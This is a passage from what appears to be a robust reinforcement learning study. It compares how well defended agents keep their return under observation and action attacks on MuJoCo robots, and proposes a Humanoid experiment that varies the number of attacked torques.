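The gain does not shrink as the number of torques rises from three to eight. It is largest on Ant for every method with an Ant result except OA-PPO, but this is mostly due to the scale of the scores. An attacked PPO agent can score −3,107 on Ant, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, while a Hopper that falls over ends its episode with a score near zero.

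A fairer measure is the share of normal return that an agent keeps under attack, which shows no steady trend. In Li and colleagues' tests, BARPO kept 36% on Hopper, 57% on Walker2d, 66% on HalfCheetah and 56% on Ant. WocaR-PPO kept 25% on Walker2d and 48% on HalfCheetah, even though both robots have six torques and 17 observed values.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of torques. Ant also has a different body, a different reward and far more observed numbers than Hopper, and attacks on its observations have twice the budget. There is less evidence for Humanoid, where the search should be hardest. Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on it, but SA-PPO does not search for the worst-case action, and Nie and colleagues report no results under attack for Humanoid.

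A cleaner experiment would use only Humanoid and let an action attacker change 1, 3, 8 or all 17 of its torques. The search would get the same number of critic evaluations in each case, and a much longer search would provide a reference value. If the shorter search gets worse with more torques, the gap between its value and the reference should widen.
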